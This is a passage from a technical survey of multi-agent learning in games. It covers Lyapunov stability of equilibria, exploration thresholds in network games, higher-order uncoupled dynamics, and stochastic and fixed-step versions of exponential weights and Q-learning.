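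The proof picks a frequency at which the delay is too long and builds a game in which play circles at roughly that speed. For this filter the payoff matrix is approximately

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −0.15 | −2.59 | 2.74 |
| **2** | 2.74 | −0.15 | −2.59 |
| **3** | −2.59 | 2.74 | −0.15 |

Adding 0.15 to every entry, which does not affect learning, gives rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 2.89 and a loss scores −2.44. Under the ordinary replicator dynamic, a small disturbance shrinks by about a quarter on each lap around the equilibrium, but with the filter it can grow by about 17% per lap. With only two actions, play cannot circle in this way, and the mixed equilibrium of every strictly contractive matrix game remains stable under this filter.

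Outside contractive games, even a passive filter may not help. The August paper gives the three-action game

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| **2** | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | −2 |

where the even mix is an equilibrium. If some players move from action 2 to action 1, action 1 becomes more attractive, so the move reinforces itself. A disturbance that grows as e^(st) can sustain itself if

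λ(1/s + g(s)) = 1

where g is the filter and λ measures the strength of the feedback, here 1. For s near zero the left-hand side is enormous, because of the term 1/s, and for large s it approaches zero. It must therefore equal 1 at some positive s, whatever stable filter of this kind the players use. The same argument applies to any isolated interior equilibrium with a positive real λ, including the mixed equilibrium when one population plays the coordination game against itself. It leaves open what unstable filters could do, which certain mixed equilibria in general games may require.

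The term 1/s comes from accumulating payoffs, which is also what makes the interior rest points Nash equilibria. Abdelraouf and colleagues escape the difficulty by letting old payoffs fade from the score:

ż = kp − az.

Written in terms of probabilities, this is smooth Q-learning with T = a/k, running k times as fast. For any game with smooth payoffs, a large enough T makes some QRE locally asymptotically stable. In the three-action example, the even mix becomes stable once T exceeds 1. In that example the QRE is also a Nash equilibrium, but in general raising T to get stability also raises the T ln n limit on how much a player could gain by deviating.

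### How much exploration does a network need?

Exploration can also give global convergence when many agents play two-player games with their neighbours in a network. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that smooth Q-learning converges to a unique QRE if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > ½δd.

Here d is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has, and δ is the largest value of ‖A + Bᵀ‖ over all links, where A and B are the payoff matrices of the two agents on a link. δ measures how far the games are from zero-sum. If every link is zero-sum, δ is zero and any positive exploration is enough.

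The threshold comes from bounding the rate of change of the KL divergence from the QRE. In a zero-sum network, the payoff terms in this rate cancel. In other networks they can increase the rate, but by at most ½δd times the squared distance from the QRE. Exploration decreases the rate by at least T times the same squared distance. If T is above the threshold, exploration outweighs the payoff terms everywhere except at the QRE, so the divergence falls and play converges to the QRE. The QRE is unique for the same reason as in zero-sum networks.

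The number of agents matters only through the shape of the network. On a ring each agent has two neighbours, however many agents there are. If everyone is connected to everyone else, d grows with every new agent. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, give a tighter bound for networks that use the same game on every link. It replaces d with another norm of the network's connection matrix. For a star, in which one central agent is linked to all the others, this norm is only √(N − 1) with N agents. If every link carries the coordination game, for which δ = 4, the thresholds are:

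| Network | 15 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 4 | 4 |
| Star | 7.5 | 19.9 |
| Fully connected | 28 | 198 |

These thresholds are sufficient but can be far higher than necessary. For two players of the coordination game, the theorem requires T > 2, but only one QRE remains once T passes about 0.32. The T needed for a unique QRE does grow with the size of a fully connected network, however. If all 15 agents use the same mix, each faces 14 copies of the two-player game, so several QREs exist until T reaches about 4.5. The threshold grows because each agent adds up payoffs from more neighbours. If agents received the average payoff instead, δ would shrink as the network grew and the threshold would stay the same.

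Hussain and colleagues also looked for the lowest exploration rate at which simulated play settled. In two three-action games, this rate stayed level as they added agents to a ring but rose linearly as they added agents to a fully connected network. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) find a similar pattern in randomly generated competitive games where all agents have the same number of neighbours. The boundary between stable and unstable learning depends on the number of neighbours, the exploration rate and how strongly neighbours' payoffs oppose each other, but not on the total number of agents. Their calculation describes average behaviour and is exact only as the number of actions tends to infinity.

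Since high exploration can keep agents far from a Nash equilibrium, Hussain and colleagues propose starting with exploration rates above the threshold and then lowering them. Each time the agents reach a QRE, a central coordinator finds the agent that could gain most by deviating and reduces only that agent's exploration rate. The process stops when learning no longer converges, and the agents keep the last QRE they reached.

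## What can be proved near a single equilibrium?

Most games are not potential, zero-sum or contractive games. Many also have several equilibria, so play cannot reach the same one from every starting point. One can still ask whether play returns to a particular equilibrium after a small disturbance, which depends only on how the learning rule behaves near that equilibrium.

### Linearisation

Let e be the deviation of the state from a rest point. If the learning equations are smooth, they are nearly linear for small deviations:

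ė ≈ Ae

The Jacobian matrix A gives how much each coordinate's velocity changes when any coordinate changes slightly. In a linear system, disturbances grow or shrink as exp(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of A. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the rest point is asymptotically stable and small disturbances die out exponentially. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the rest point is unstable.

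In the coordination game under the replicator dynamic, both eigenvalues are −2 at (A, A) and −1 at (B, B), so both strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. Near the mixed equilibrium, the equations are ė₁ = ⅔e₂ and ė₂ = ⅔e₁. Their eigenvalues are ⅔ and −⅔, so the mixed equilibrium is a saddle.

Linearisation also supplies a Lyapunov function. Choose a positive definite matrix Q, such as the identity matrix, and solve

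AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. This is a set of ordinary linear equations. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, there is exactly one solution, and V = e · Pe is positive away from the rest point and falls at the rate e · Qe in the linear system. Close to the rest point, the terms that the linear approximation leaves out are too small to reverse this fall, so V is a strict Lyapunov function for the full dynamic as well.

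Take matching pennies when only the first player explores, with T₁ = 1. With e₁ = x − ½ and e₂ = y − ½, the linear equations are

ė₁ = −e₁ + e₂, ė₂ = −e₁

and the identity matrix for Q gives

V = e₁² − e₁e₂ + 1.5e₂².

The KL divergence stops falling whenever x = ½, so the earlier proof for this case needed LaSalle's principle. The term −e₁e₂ makes the new V fall at those points as well. But the earlier proof covered every interior starting point, while the new V works only near the equilibrium. At (0.95, 0.5), for example, V rises at a rate of about 0.08.

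Linearisation decides nothing if the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. In matching pennies without exploration they are i and −i, and play circles. Now consider

ė₁ = e₂ − ce₁r², ė₂ = −e₁ − ce₂r²

where r² = e₁² + e₂². The eigenvalues are again i and −i, whatever the value of c. But r² changes at the rate −2cr⁴, so disturbances die out if c is positive and grow if c is negative. The outcome depends entirely on terms that linearisation drops.

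This gap affects every fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which every player uses every action. Toonsi and Shamma show that under the replicator dynamic the eigenvalues at such an equilibrium add up to zero, because a player's own mix does not affect the payoff to each of that player's actions. The real parts therefore cannot all be negative. Either some eigenvalue has a positive real part and the equilibrium is unstable, or all the real parts are zero and the eigenvalues do not determine whether it is stable.

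### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Biologists use a local condition of their own for a population that plays against itself. Let u(y, x) be the expected payoff of a player who uses the mix y when the population's mix is x. A mix x̂ is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if

u(x̂, x) > u(x, x)

for every other mix x near x̂. This is the definition in *The Kullback-Leibler Divergence as a Lyapunov Function for Incentive Based Game Dynamics* (2012). If a few mutants push the population from x̂ to x, players who still use x̂ earn more than the average.

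Under the replicator dynamic for one population,

d/dt KL(x̂‖x) = u(x, x) − u(x̂, x).

The right-hand side is negative near x̂ exactly when x̂ is an ESS. An interior mix is therefore an ESS if and only if the KL divergence from it is a local Lyapunov function, as *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) states. For example, the even mix is an ESS in rock-paper-scissors when a win scores 2 and a loss scores −1. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) extends the result to rules whose growth rates rank all mixes in the same order as payoffs, although these rules follow the same paths as the replicator dynamic at different speeds. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) uses the same divergence for the round-by-round rule with suitable step sizes.

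With two actions, an interior rest point is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic only if it is an ESS. With more actions, *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games* (2024) notes, a mix can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS. An example is the game

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| **2** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **3** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The eigenvalues at the even mix are about −0.33 ± 0.47i, so the even mix is asymptotically stable. But if a tenth of the population moves from action 3 to action 1, the average payoff is 0.05 higher than what the even mix would earn, and the KL divergence rises at that rate. The quadratic function (x₁ − ⅓)² + 9(x₃ − ⅓)², which comes from the linearised equations, falls at every state close to the equilibrium, so it proves that the equilibrium is stable.

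### Why only strict equilibria attract

Suppose two separate players, each using the replicator dynamic, play rock-paper-scissors with a win scoring 2 and a loss −1. A disturbance from the even mix shrinks at a rate of 1/6 if it moves both players' mixes in the same direction, but grows at that rate if it moves them in opposite directions. The even mix is therefore unstable between separate players, although it attracts a population that plays against itself.

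Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, prove that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable when separate players follow the regularised leader, whether they use the entropy penalty that gives the replicator dynamic or another penalty. This rules out every fully mixed equilibrium. Earlier work had shown that all strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, so under these rules an equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is strict.

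The proof uses the fact that the dynamics conserve volume in the space of score differences. This holds in every game, and it also explains recurrence in zero-sum games. A small region around a fully mixed equilibrium has a finite, positive volume. If the equilibrium were asymptotically stable, the region would have to shrink towards a single point, which is impossible because its volume is conserved. This settles the case of imaginary eigenvalues, which linearisation left open.

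Strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable even when the dynamics conserve volume, because they correspond to infinitely large score differences. In the coordination game, both players choose A with probability above 0.9 in the region where both log-odds exceed 2.2. This region is infinite, so it can keep moving outwards without losing volume.

An equilibrium may also be partially mixed, with some actions unused. Under the replicator dynamic, unused actions stay unused, so the equilibrium could be asymptotically stable only if it were also asymptotically stable in the smaller game that contains only the used actions, where it is fully mixed. Flokas and colleagues show that, with penalties that let a player drop an action completely, players near a stable equilibrium would drop the unused actions in finite time, and play would then follow the smaller game.

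The theorem requires the equilibrium to be quasi-strict, meaning that each player uses all of their best replies with positive probability. In almost all games, every equilibrium is quasi-strict. The theorem also requires a strongly convex and sufficiently smooth penalty, and scores that accumulate payoffs without discounting old ones. Under smooth Q-learning, old payoffs fade from the scores and volume shrinks, so the equilibrium of matching pennies can be asymptotically stable.

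The theorem does not rule out weaker kinds of stability. Without exploration, the equilibrium of matching pennies is still Lyapunov stable. Sets can also be asymptotically stable, and Flokas and colleagues prove that under entropy-like penalties every such set contains at least one profile of pure strategies.

With noisy payoffs, one unlucky estimate can push play away from an equilibrium permanently. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) therefore require convergence only with high probability. For any probability below 1, play that starts close enough to the equilibrium must stay close and converge to it with at least that probability. They prove that under regularised learning in discrete rounds, an equilibrium has this property if and only if it is strict.

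For strict equilibria, their Lyapunov function is the Fenchel coupling,

h(p) + h*(s) − Σ pᵢsᵢ

summed over players, where p is the equilibrium mix, s the scores and h the penalty. Apart from the constant h(p), it is the quantity that regularised learning conserves in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. In continuous time it changes at the rate Σ vᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ), which is negative near a strict equilibrium because every deviation loses. Noise can raise it in a given round, so the proof requires step sizes that add up to infinity while the accumulated effects of bias and variance stay finite. Players who see only their own payoffs can meet these conditions if their step sizes shrink slightly faster than n^(−2/3) and their exploration slightly faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the round.

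For mixed equilibria, the proof assumes that two of the actions a player uses keep giving different payoff signals. In matching pennies, the realised payoffs of heads and tails always differ by 2. If a player sees both payoffs and uses a step size of 0.1, their probability of playing heads moves from 0.5 to about 0.45 or 0.55 in one round, so play cannot stay within 0.04 of equilibrium, however close it starts. This argument covers only a single round, so it does not show how far play eventually drifts.

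### How much of a basin can a function certify?

Once we know that an equilibrium attracts nearby play, we still need to find how near play must start. With a Lyapunov function V, we can guarantee convergence from any start in the largest bounded set V ≤ c in which V falls everywhere except at the equilibrium. In the coordination game under the replicator dynamic, we can compare this set with the true basin of (A, A), where x + y + √(xy) > 1.

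The potential u certifies the square where x and y both exceed 1/3, since play that starts there cannot leave.

For V = −ln x − ln y, the sum of the KL divergences from (A, A), the learning equations give

dV/dt = −[4(x + y) − 6xy − 2].

The level sets of V are the curves xy = k. On each curve the bracket is smallest at x = y = √k, where it equals 2(3√k − 1)(1 − √k). This is positive for k between 1/9 and 1, so V certifies the region where xy exceeds 1/9.

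Linearisation gives a third candidate Lyapunov function. Both eigenvalues at (A, A) are −2, so solving the equation for P with Q equal to four times the identity gives V = (1 − x)² + (1 − y)², the squared distance from (A, A). V decreases along trajectories everywhere within about 0.943 of (A, A), which is the distance to the mixed equilibrium.

| Function | Certified region | Share of the square |
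|---|---|---|
| Potential u | x and y both above 1/3 | 44% |
| −ln x − ln y | xy above 1/9 | 64% |
| (1 − x)² + (1 − y)² | within 0.943 of (A, A) | 70% |
| True basin | x + y + √(xy) above 1 | 74% |

All three certified regions stop at the mixed equilibrium because play does not move there, so no function can decrease. Their edges bend away from that point differently. Only the squared distance can be used to prove that play starting at (0.95, 0.1) will reach (A, A). Play starting at (0.97, 0.04) also reaches (A, A), but none of the three functions can be used to prove it.

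A certified region is therefore a lower bound on the basin, and its size depends on the function. Failure to certify a starting point is not evidence that play from there goes elsewhere. The KL divergence covered more starting points than the quadratic function in matching pennies with one explorer but covers fewer here, so neither type of function is always better. Computer searches can find functions that certify larger regions.

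The size of a basin also affects expected payoffs. Panageas and Piliouras weight the payoff at each equilibrium by the volume of its basin, which gives the average over random starts. In the coordination game this average is about 1.74 per player. The 64% region alone is enough to prove an average of at least 1.64, since almost every other start leads to an equilibrium that pays at least 1.

### Making a mixed equilibrium attract

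Higher-order learning can make a fully mixed equilibrium asymptotically stable. A standard test case is James Jordan's three-player game, in which each player has two actions. The first player gets 1 for mismatching the second, the second for mismatching the third, and the third for mismatching the first. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

Under gradient play, which moves each player's mix in the direction of higher payoffs, the eigenvalues at this equilibrium are −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i, so play spirals outwards. If the players instead respond to a forecast of their payoffs one unit of time ahead, which they make by comparing current payoffs with a rapidly updated average, each eigenvalue μ becomes approximately μ/(1 − μ). The pair 0.5 ± 0.87i becomes −0.5 ± 0.87i, so play spirals inwards.

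Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that for any isolated fully mixed equilibrium in a game made up of pairwise interactions, some higher-order version of gradient play can stabilise it. The rules are uncoupled, meaning no player's rule depends directly on the other players' payoff functions. In their simulations of Jordan's game, only one player needed to forecast, while the other two used ordinary gradient play.

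Toonsi and Shamma (2026) extend the result to the replicator dynamic and to all finite games. The equilibrium must be regular, which here means that, to a first approximation, every small joint deviation changes some player's relative payoffs. Equilibria are regular in almost all games. The same learning rule also works for games with slightly different payoffs.

In their construction, each player applies the ordinary rule to payoffs corrected by a filter. The filter responds to changes in payoffs and can stay at zero when payoffs are constant, so the equilibrium remains a rest point. The proof treats choosing the filters as a decentralised control problem, in which several controllers must stabilise one system although each sees only part of it. A known test shows that suitable filters exist. Because the filters add variables of their own, the eigenvalues no longer have to sum to zero.

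This is an existence theorem. Whoever designs the filters needs to know the game, and Toonsi and Shamma give no method for the players to find the right parameters themselves. They say in the 2023 paper that they don't offer these rules as a description of how people learn or as a recommended way to compute equilibria.

### No rule works for every game

Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant m can change whether learning converges, even though it leaves the best replies and equilibria unchanged. If the first player's payoffs in Jordan's game are multiplied by m, the forecast described above stabilises the equilibrium only when m is roughly between 1/8 and 8. Below this range, the forecasts add too little to stop the outward spiral, and above it, the players overreact to them.

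Toonsi and Shamma prove that every linear higher-order version of gradient play fails for some m. In one of their examples, the equilibrium is stable at m = 1 but unstable when m is above about 3 or below about 0.11.

The 2026 paper gives a broader result that also covers nonlinear rules. It compares two four-player games in which each player has the same payoff matrix and only who plays whom differs. In one game the players form a cycle: player 1's payoff depends on player 2, player 2's on player 3, player 3's on player 4, and player 4's on player 1. In the other, players 1 and 4 play each other, and so do players 2 and 3. Both games can have the same fully mixed equilibrium, such as everyone choosing each of four actions a quarter of the time. Toonsi and Shamma prove that no set of smooth uncoupled rules, one for each player, can make this equilibrium locally exponentially stable in both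 games.

The proof compares the determinants of the two Jacobians. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose product is positive. So if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the determinant's sign depends only on the size of the matrix. The two Jacobians have the same size, but switching from one game to the other swaps the columns for players 2 and 4. If the number of actions is even, this takes an odd number of column swaps, which reverses the determinant's sign. At least one of the Jacobians must therefore have an eigenvalue whose real part is not negative.

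### When is a learning rule natural?

Almost every fully mixed equilibrium has some higher-order rule that can stabilise it, so it matters whether that rule is a plausible way to learn. Toonsi and Shamma propose a minimal test, the asymptotic best response property, which requires a player's expected payoff to approach the best available whenever the payoffs of the player's actions settle to constants. Gradient play and fictitious play pass this test, as do replicator dynamics if the player starts with some probability on every action. A higher-order version of a rule that passes also passes if its filter is internally stable, meaning that the filter's variables settle when payoffs are constant.

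In the coordination game, no internally stable filters can stabilise the mixed equilibrium. The reason is the same as in the three-action game that no stable filter could stabilise. If g₁ and g₂ describe the two players' filters, a disturbance that grows as exp(st) can sustain itself under the replicator dynamic when

s² = (4/9)(1 + g₁(s))(1 + g₂(s)).

The right-hand side is greater at s = 0, where the filters add nothing, and the left-hand side is greater for large s. With stable filters, the two sides are therefore equal at some positive s. With an unstable filter, they may not be equal at any positive s, because the filter's response becomes infinite at some positive s.

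Toonsi and Shamma apply such a filter to a coordination game that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Both players start at 75% on the first action, and play converges to the mixed equilibrium, an even mix. The first player's filter, however, is unstable. If that player faces constant payoffs of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the filter's internal variable grows without limit and the player ends up always choosing the second action. So if the opponent stopped learning and always chose the first action, this player would end up mismatching every time. Play converges to the mixed equilibrium only because both players keep reacting to each other.

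Other mixed equilibria do not require this behaviour. Toonsi and Shamma prove that internally stable filters are enough for isolated fully mixed equilibria in zero-sum network games under gradient play, where the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. They are also enough in one coordination game with three actions, where the eigenvalues are about ±1.17 ± 0.20i and none is a positive real number. In that game, ordinary forecasting makes nearby play converge to the fully mixed equilibrium, although the basin of attraction is relatively small.

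The three strict equilibria of that game also remain asymptotically stable. Toonsi and Shamma prove this for gradient play with internally stable filters in any game made up of pairwise interactions. Their Lyapunov function combines the squared distance from the strict equilibrium with quadratic terms for the filters, one of which comes from the matrix equation used in linearisation.

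## Do the proofs carry over to the algorithms that agents run?

Most of the proofs so far concern differential equations, in which strategies change continuously and players know what every action would earn. Agents differ from this model in several ways, any of which can invalidate a Lyapunov argument: they act in rounds, take steps of finite size, estimate payoffs from noisy samples, and often store what they learn in a neural network.

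### Steps that shrink

Suppose agents update their joint state z in round k by

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + ηₖ [f(zₖ) + noise]

where ηₖ is the step size and ż = f(z) is the differential equation. Stochastic approximation is the theory that connects the two. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning*, present it, together with Lyapunov theory, as the key tool for analysing learning in games.

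The standard theorem in Benaïm (1999), *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*, requires the state to stay bounded, as probabilities do. It also requires the noise to average zero given the past and have bounded variance. The step sizes must add up to infinity, because their sum is the time that passes in the differential equation and learning would otherwise stop early. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the total effect of the noise still to come shrinks to zero. Steps of 1/k meet both conditions, while steps of 1/√k fail the second.

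Under these conditions, the agents follow the differential equation ever more closely. The set of states they keep coming back to is then internally chain transitive, which means that one can get from any state in the set to any other, without leaving it, by following the equation for long stretches with arbitrarily small jumps in between. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin extended the theorem in 2005 to rules such as best-response dynamics, where ties between best responses allow the state to move in several directions.

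This conclusion is weaker than convergence, even if every trajectory of the differential equation converges. In the earlier example of a state that moves around a circle at speed 1 − cos θ, a small jump past the rest point θ = 0 starts another lap, so the whole circle is internally chain transitive. With steps of k^(−0.6), which meet both conditions, the state keeps going round. Without noise it would be about 0.8k^(−0.4) short of 0 in round k, but noise with variance 1 can move it much further, by about 2.2k^(−0.1), over the remaining rounds. With steps of 1/k, the noise fades fast enough for the state to stop.

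A Lyapunov function V can rule out such laps if it has one extra property. Let Λ be the set of states from which V stays constant, and suppose V falls along every other trajectory. The values V takes on Λ must not fill any interval. If V takes the values 1 and 2 on Λ but never 1.5, then wherever V equals 1.5 it falls by at least some fixed amount per unit of time, and jumps smaller than that cannot carry the state up past 1.5. If the values filled an interval, the state could climb along a continuum of rest points in tiny jumps. With the extra property, every internally chain transitive set lies inside Λ, so the agents converge to Λ.

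In the coordination game under the replicator dynamic, V = 2 − u takes only four values on the five rest points, so the property holds. It also holds for the duality gap under best-response dynamics in zero-sum games, since the gap is zero at every equilibrium. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, use stochastic approximation to carry convergence over to a version of fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games. Their result allows players to update their beliefs and their estimates of future payoffs at the same speed, but it requires that play can reach every state from every other within a fixed number of rounds, whatever the players do.

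The property fails in matching pennies under the replicator dynamic. V is constant along every trajectory, so Λ is the whole space and the theorem does not rule out play that cycles forever.

### Steps of a fixed size

Agents often keep their step size constant. In *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) explain that constant steps are easier to tune and that shrinking ones can make learning extremely slow. They add that developers keep learning rates effectively constant even for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

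With a constant step η, exponential weights spirals away from the equilibrium of matching pennies. Let a and b be the players' log-odds of heads, so that 2x − 1 = tanh(a/2) and 2y − 1 = tanh(b/2). Each round changes them to

a′ = a + 2η tanh(b/2), b′ = b − 2η tanh(a/2).

In these coordinates, the KL divergence from (½, ½) is

V = ln cosh(a/2) + ln cosh(b/2).

Its slopes are ½ tanh(a/2) and ½ tanh(b/2). Multiplying each slope by the corresponding step and adding gives

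η tanh(a/2) tanh(b/2) − η tanh(b/2) tanh(a/2) = 0.

The step is therefore tangent to the contour line of V. In continuous time, play would follow the contour and V would stay constant. But V is strictly convex, so its contours curve away from their tangents, and a straight step of any length ends on a higher contour. V rises in every round unless play is at the equilibrium. Between any two contours, V rises by at least some fixed amount per round, so play eventually crosses every contour and approaches the boundary of the square.

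Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, a lap around it takes about 63 rounds and increases the distance by 37%; at η = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 rounds and adds 3%. A smaller constant step slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it. Since V can rise by at most η² in a round, a step size of 1/k in round k would raise it by no more than about 1.64 in total, and play would end up circling at a finite distance.

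*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves a lower bound on the growth of the KL divergence in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) shows that play converges to the boundary for every constant step size, including in networks of such games.

Volume changes too. In continuous time, a set of starting points keeps its area in log-odds space, but in matching pennies each round multiplies the area of a small set by

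1 + 16η² x(1 − x) y(1 − y)

which is always above 1. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) uses volume to show that in almost all zero-sum games, play does not remain within a reasonable range of a fully mixed equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors fails one of the theorem's assumptions, so this argument does not cover it.

Guarantees about average strategies carry over better than guarantees about current strategies. A standard regret bound implies that after K rounds of matching pennies with step size η, starting from uniform strategies, the duality gap of the average mixed strategies is at most 1.39/(ηK) + η. With η = 0.1, this is about 0.11 after 1,000 rounds. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves a stronger result for gradient descent with fixed steps in games with two actions per player. Average regret vanishes and the time averages converge to the equilibrium, even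 though the energy grows until play reaches the boundary.

### Two ways to stop the spiral

Exploration pulls play back towards the equilibrium. If both players of matching pennies use smooth Q-learning with exploration rate T, the equilibrium is locally stable in rounds when

η < 2T/(1 + T²).

The limit is 0.8 at T = 0.5 but only 0.02 at T = 0.01.

Alternatively, players can use optimistic exponential weights, where they count the latest payoffs twice and subtract those from the round before. This amounts to forecasting that the latest change will repeat. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies with η = 0.1, the distance to equilibrium then shrinks by about 0.5% per round instead of growing by about the same amount.

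*Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) proves that in a zero-sum game the current strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium from any interior start, if

η₁η₂M² ≤ 1/6

where η₁ and η₂ are the players' step sizes and M is the largest payoff in absolute value. In matching pennies, equal steps can be as large as 0.41, compared with 0.06 under an earlier condition by Wei and colleagues. The bound is not tight. Linearisation shows that the equilibrium of matching pennies stays locally stable until η₁η₂ reaches 1/3. Simulations in the paper also show similar behaviour in some games that are not zero-sum, which the theorem does not cover.

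### Overshooting in congestion games

In a potential game, small steps do little harm because the potential rises fast enough to offset the errors they introduce. Large steps can overshoot the potential's maximum. Suppose a large population of drivers chooses between two roads. If a share x takes the first road, the delay is 3x on that road and 1 − x on the second. The delays are equal at x = ¼, and the replicator dynamic converges there from every interior start.

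Under exponential weights, the log-odds of choosing the first road change by −η(4x − 1) each round. Near x = ¼, each round multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by about 1 − ¾η, so the equilibrium is stable only if η is below 8/3. At η = 3, the share on the first road ends up alternating between about 10% and 40%.

At η = 5, a share of 0.036% rises to 5%, then to 74%, and then falls to 0.015%. By a theorem that Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke published in 1975, two rises followed by a fall to below the start imply that the dynamics are chaotic, in the sense that there are cycles of every length and uncountably many starting shares from which play never settles into any cycle. The theorem doesn't determine what happens from a typical start.

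The step size and the delays affect the dynamics only through their product. If every delay were ten times as long, the equilibrium would lose stability at η = 0.267 and this chaos would be present at η = 0.5. Growth in traffic could therefore make a population unstable without any change in how drivers learn.

Convergence also depends on the exact form of the update rule. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) prove convergence to exact Nash equilibria when players multiply the probability of an action with cost C by 1 − εC and then rescale. The result holds for every constant ε that keeps these factors positive, so if costs can reach 3, ε must be below 1/3. They also show that the exponential version, which has no such limit on ε, can produce limit cycles and chaos even with two players and two actions.

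### Noise that does not fade

The fixed-step analysis so far assumes that each player knows the opponent's exact mix. If players in matching pennies see only which side of the coin the opponent played, each player's log-odds move up or down by 2η every round. The average step is still tangent to the contour of V, so by convexity V rises on average, even when play starts at the equilibrium.

*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies this kind of learning in zero-sum networks with a fully mixed equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. It shows that once play leaves any given closed region in the interior of the strategy space, the expected time until it returns is infinite.

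Lotidis and colleagues find a sharp division between two types of games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as quantities or bids. Let v(x) list the slopes of the players' payoffs in their own actions. The game is strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0,

(v(x) − v(y)) · (x − y) ≤ −μ|x − y|²

for all x and y. It is null-monotone if the left-hand side is always zero.

In one small example, a null-monotone game, two players choose real numbers x₁ and x₂ and follow the slopes of their payoffs, with random shocks of size σ. The first player's payoff is −x₁x₂ and the second's is x₁x₂. Without noise, play circles the equilibrium at (0, 0). With noise, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows on average by 2σ² per unit of time. The shocks sometimes bring play closer to the equilibrium, but the expected time for play to get any given amount closer than it started is infinite.

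In the strongly monotone example, each player's payoff is highest when that player chooses 0, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Play converges to this equilibrium if there is no noise. Noise keeps play fluctuating, but in the long run it is within 2σ of the equilibrium about 98% of the time.

For strongly monotone games in general, Lotidis and colleagues use the Fenchel coupling, the Lyapunov function for regularised learning, to prove that play in rounds reaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium in finite expected time. If the ball of radius r around the equilibrium lies in the interior of the strategy space, play also spends at least a fraction 1 − R²/r² of its time in that ball in the long run. R is proportional to √η, so halving it requires cutting the step size η to a quarter, which makes the bound on the time to get within 2R of the equilibrium sixteen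 times as large.

In null-monotone games where players can choose any number, the expected Fenchel coupling provably grows without limit. This holds both for constant step sizes and for shrinking step sizes whose squares sum to infinity.

The favourable half of this result does not apply directly to mixed strategies in an ordinary stage game. No game between separate players with finitely many actions is strictly contractive, so none is strongly monotone. Exploration can supply the missing contraction. For example, if both players of matching pennies see only the coins played and use smooth Q-learning with T = 0.5 and η = 0.01, each player's probability of heads eventually fluctuates around ½ with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

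### How many rounds does it take?

A drift inequality, which bounds V after each round in terms of V before it, can also bound the number of rounds to convergence, which the stochastic approximation theorem does not do.

Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, apply this to players who move a fraction η of the way towards a softmax best reply in each round. The ordinary duality gap is awkward here because it has a kink wherever the best reply changes. They smooth it by adding entropy with weight T:

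V = Σₖ maxₘ [m · vₖ + T H(m)]

where vₖ lists the payoffs of player k's actions against the opponent's current mix, and m runs over the player's own mixes. V is at least as large as the duality gap, so a small V guarantees that play is close to equilibrium. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and at most n actions per player, they prove

V_next ≤ (1 − η)V + 2n²η²/T + 2ηT ln n.

The first term on the right is the decline that Harris found in continuous time. The second comes from moving in finite steps, and it grows as T shrinks because V then curves more sharply. The third comes from using softmax replies instead of exact ones.

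Repeating the inequality over K rounds gives a duality gap of at most

(1 − η)ᴷV₁ + 2n²η/T + 2T ln n

where V₁ is the starting value. This bounds the current strategies, not just their averages. For any game with two actions per player, T = 0.036 and η = 0.00018 guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 after about 30,000 rounds. A gap of 0.01 takes about 4 million. In general, the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the target gap.

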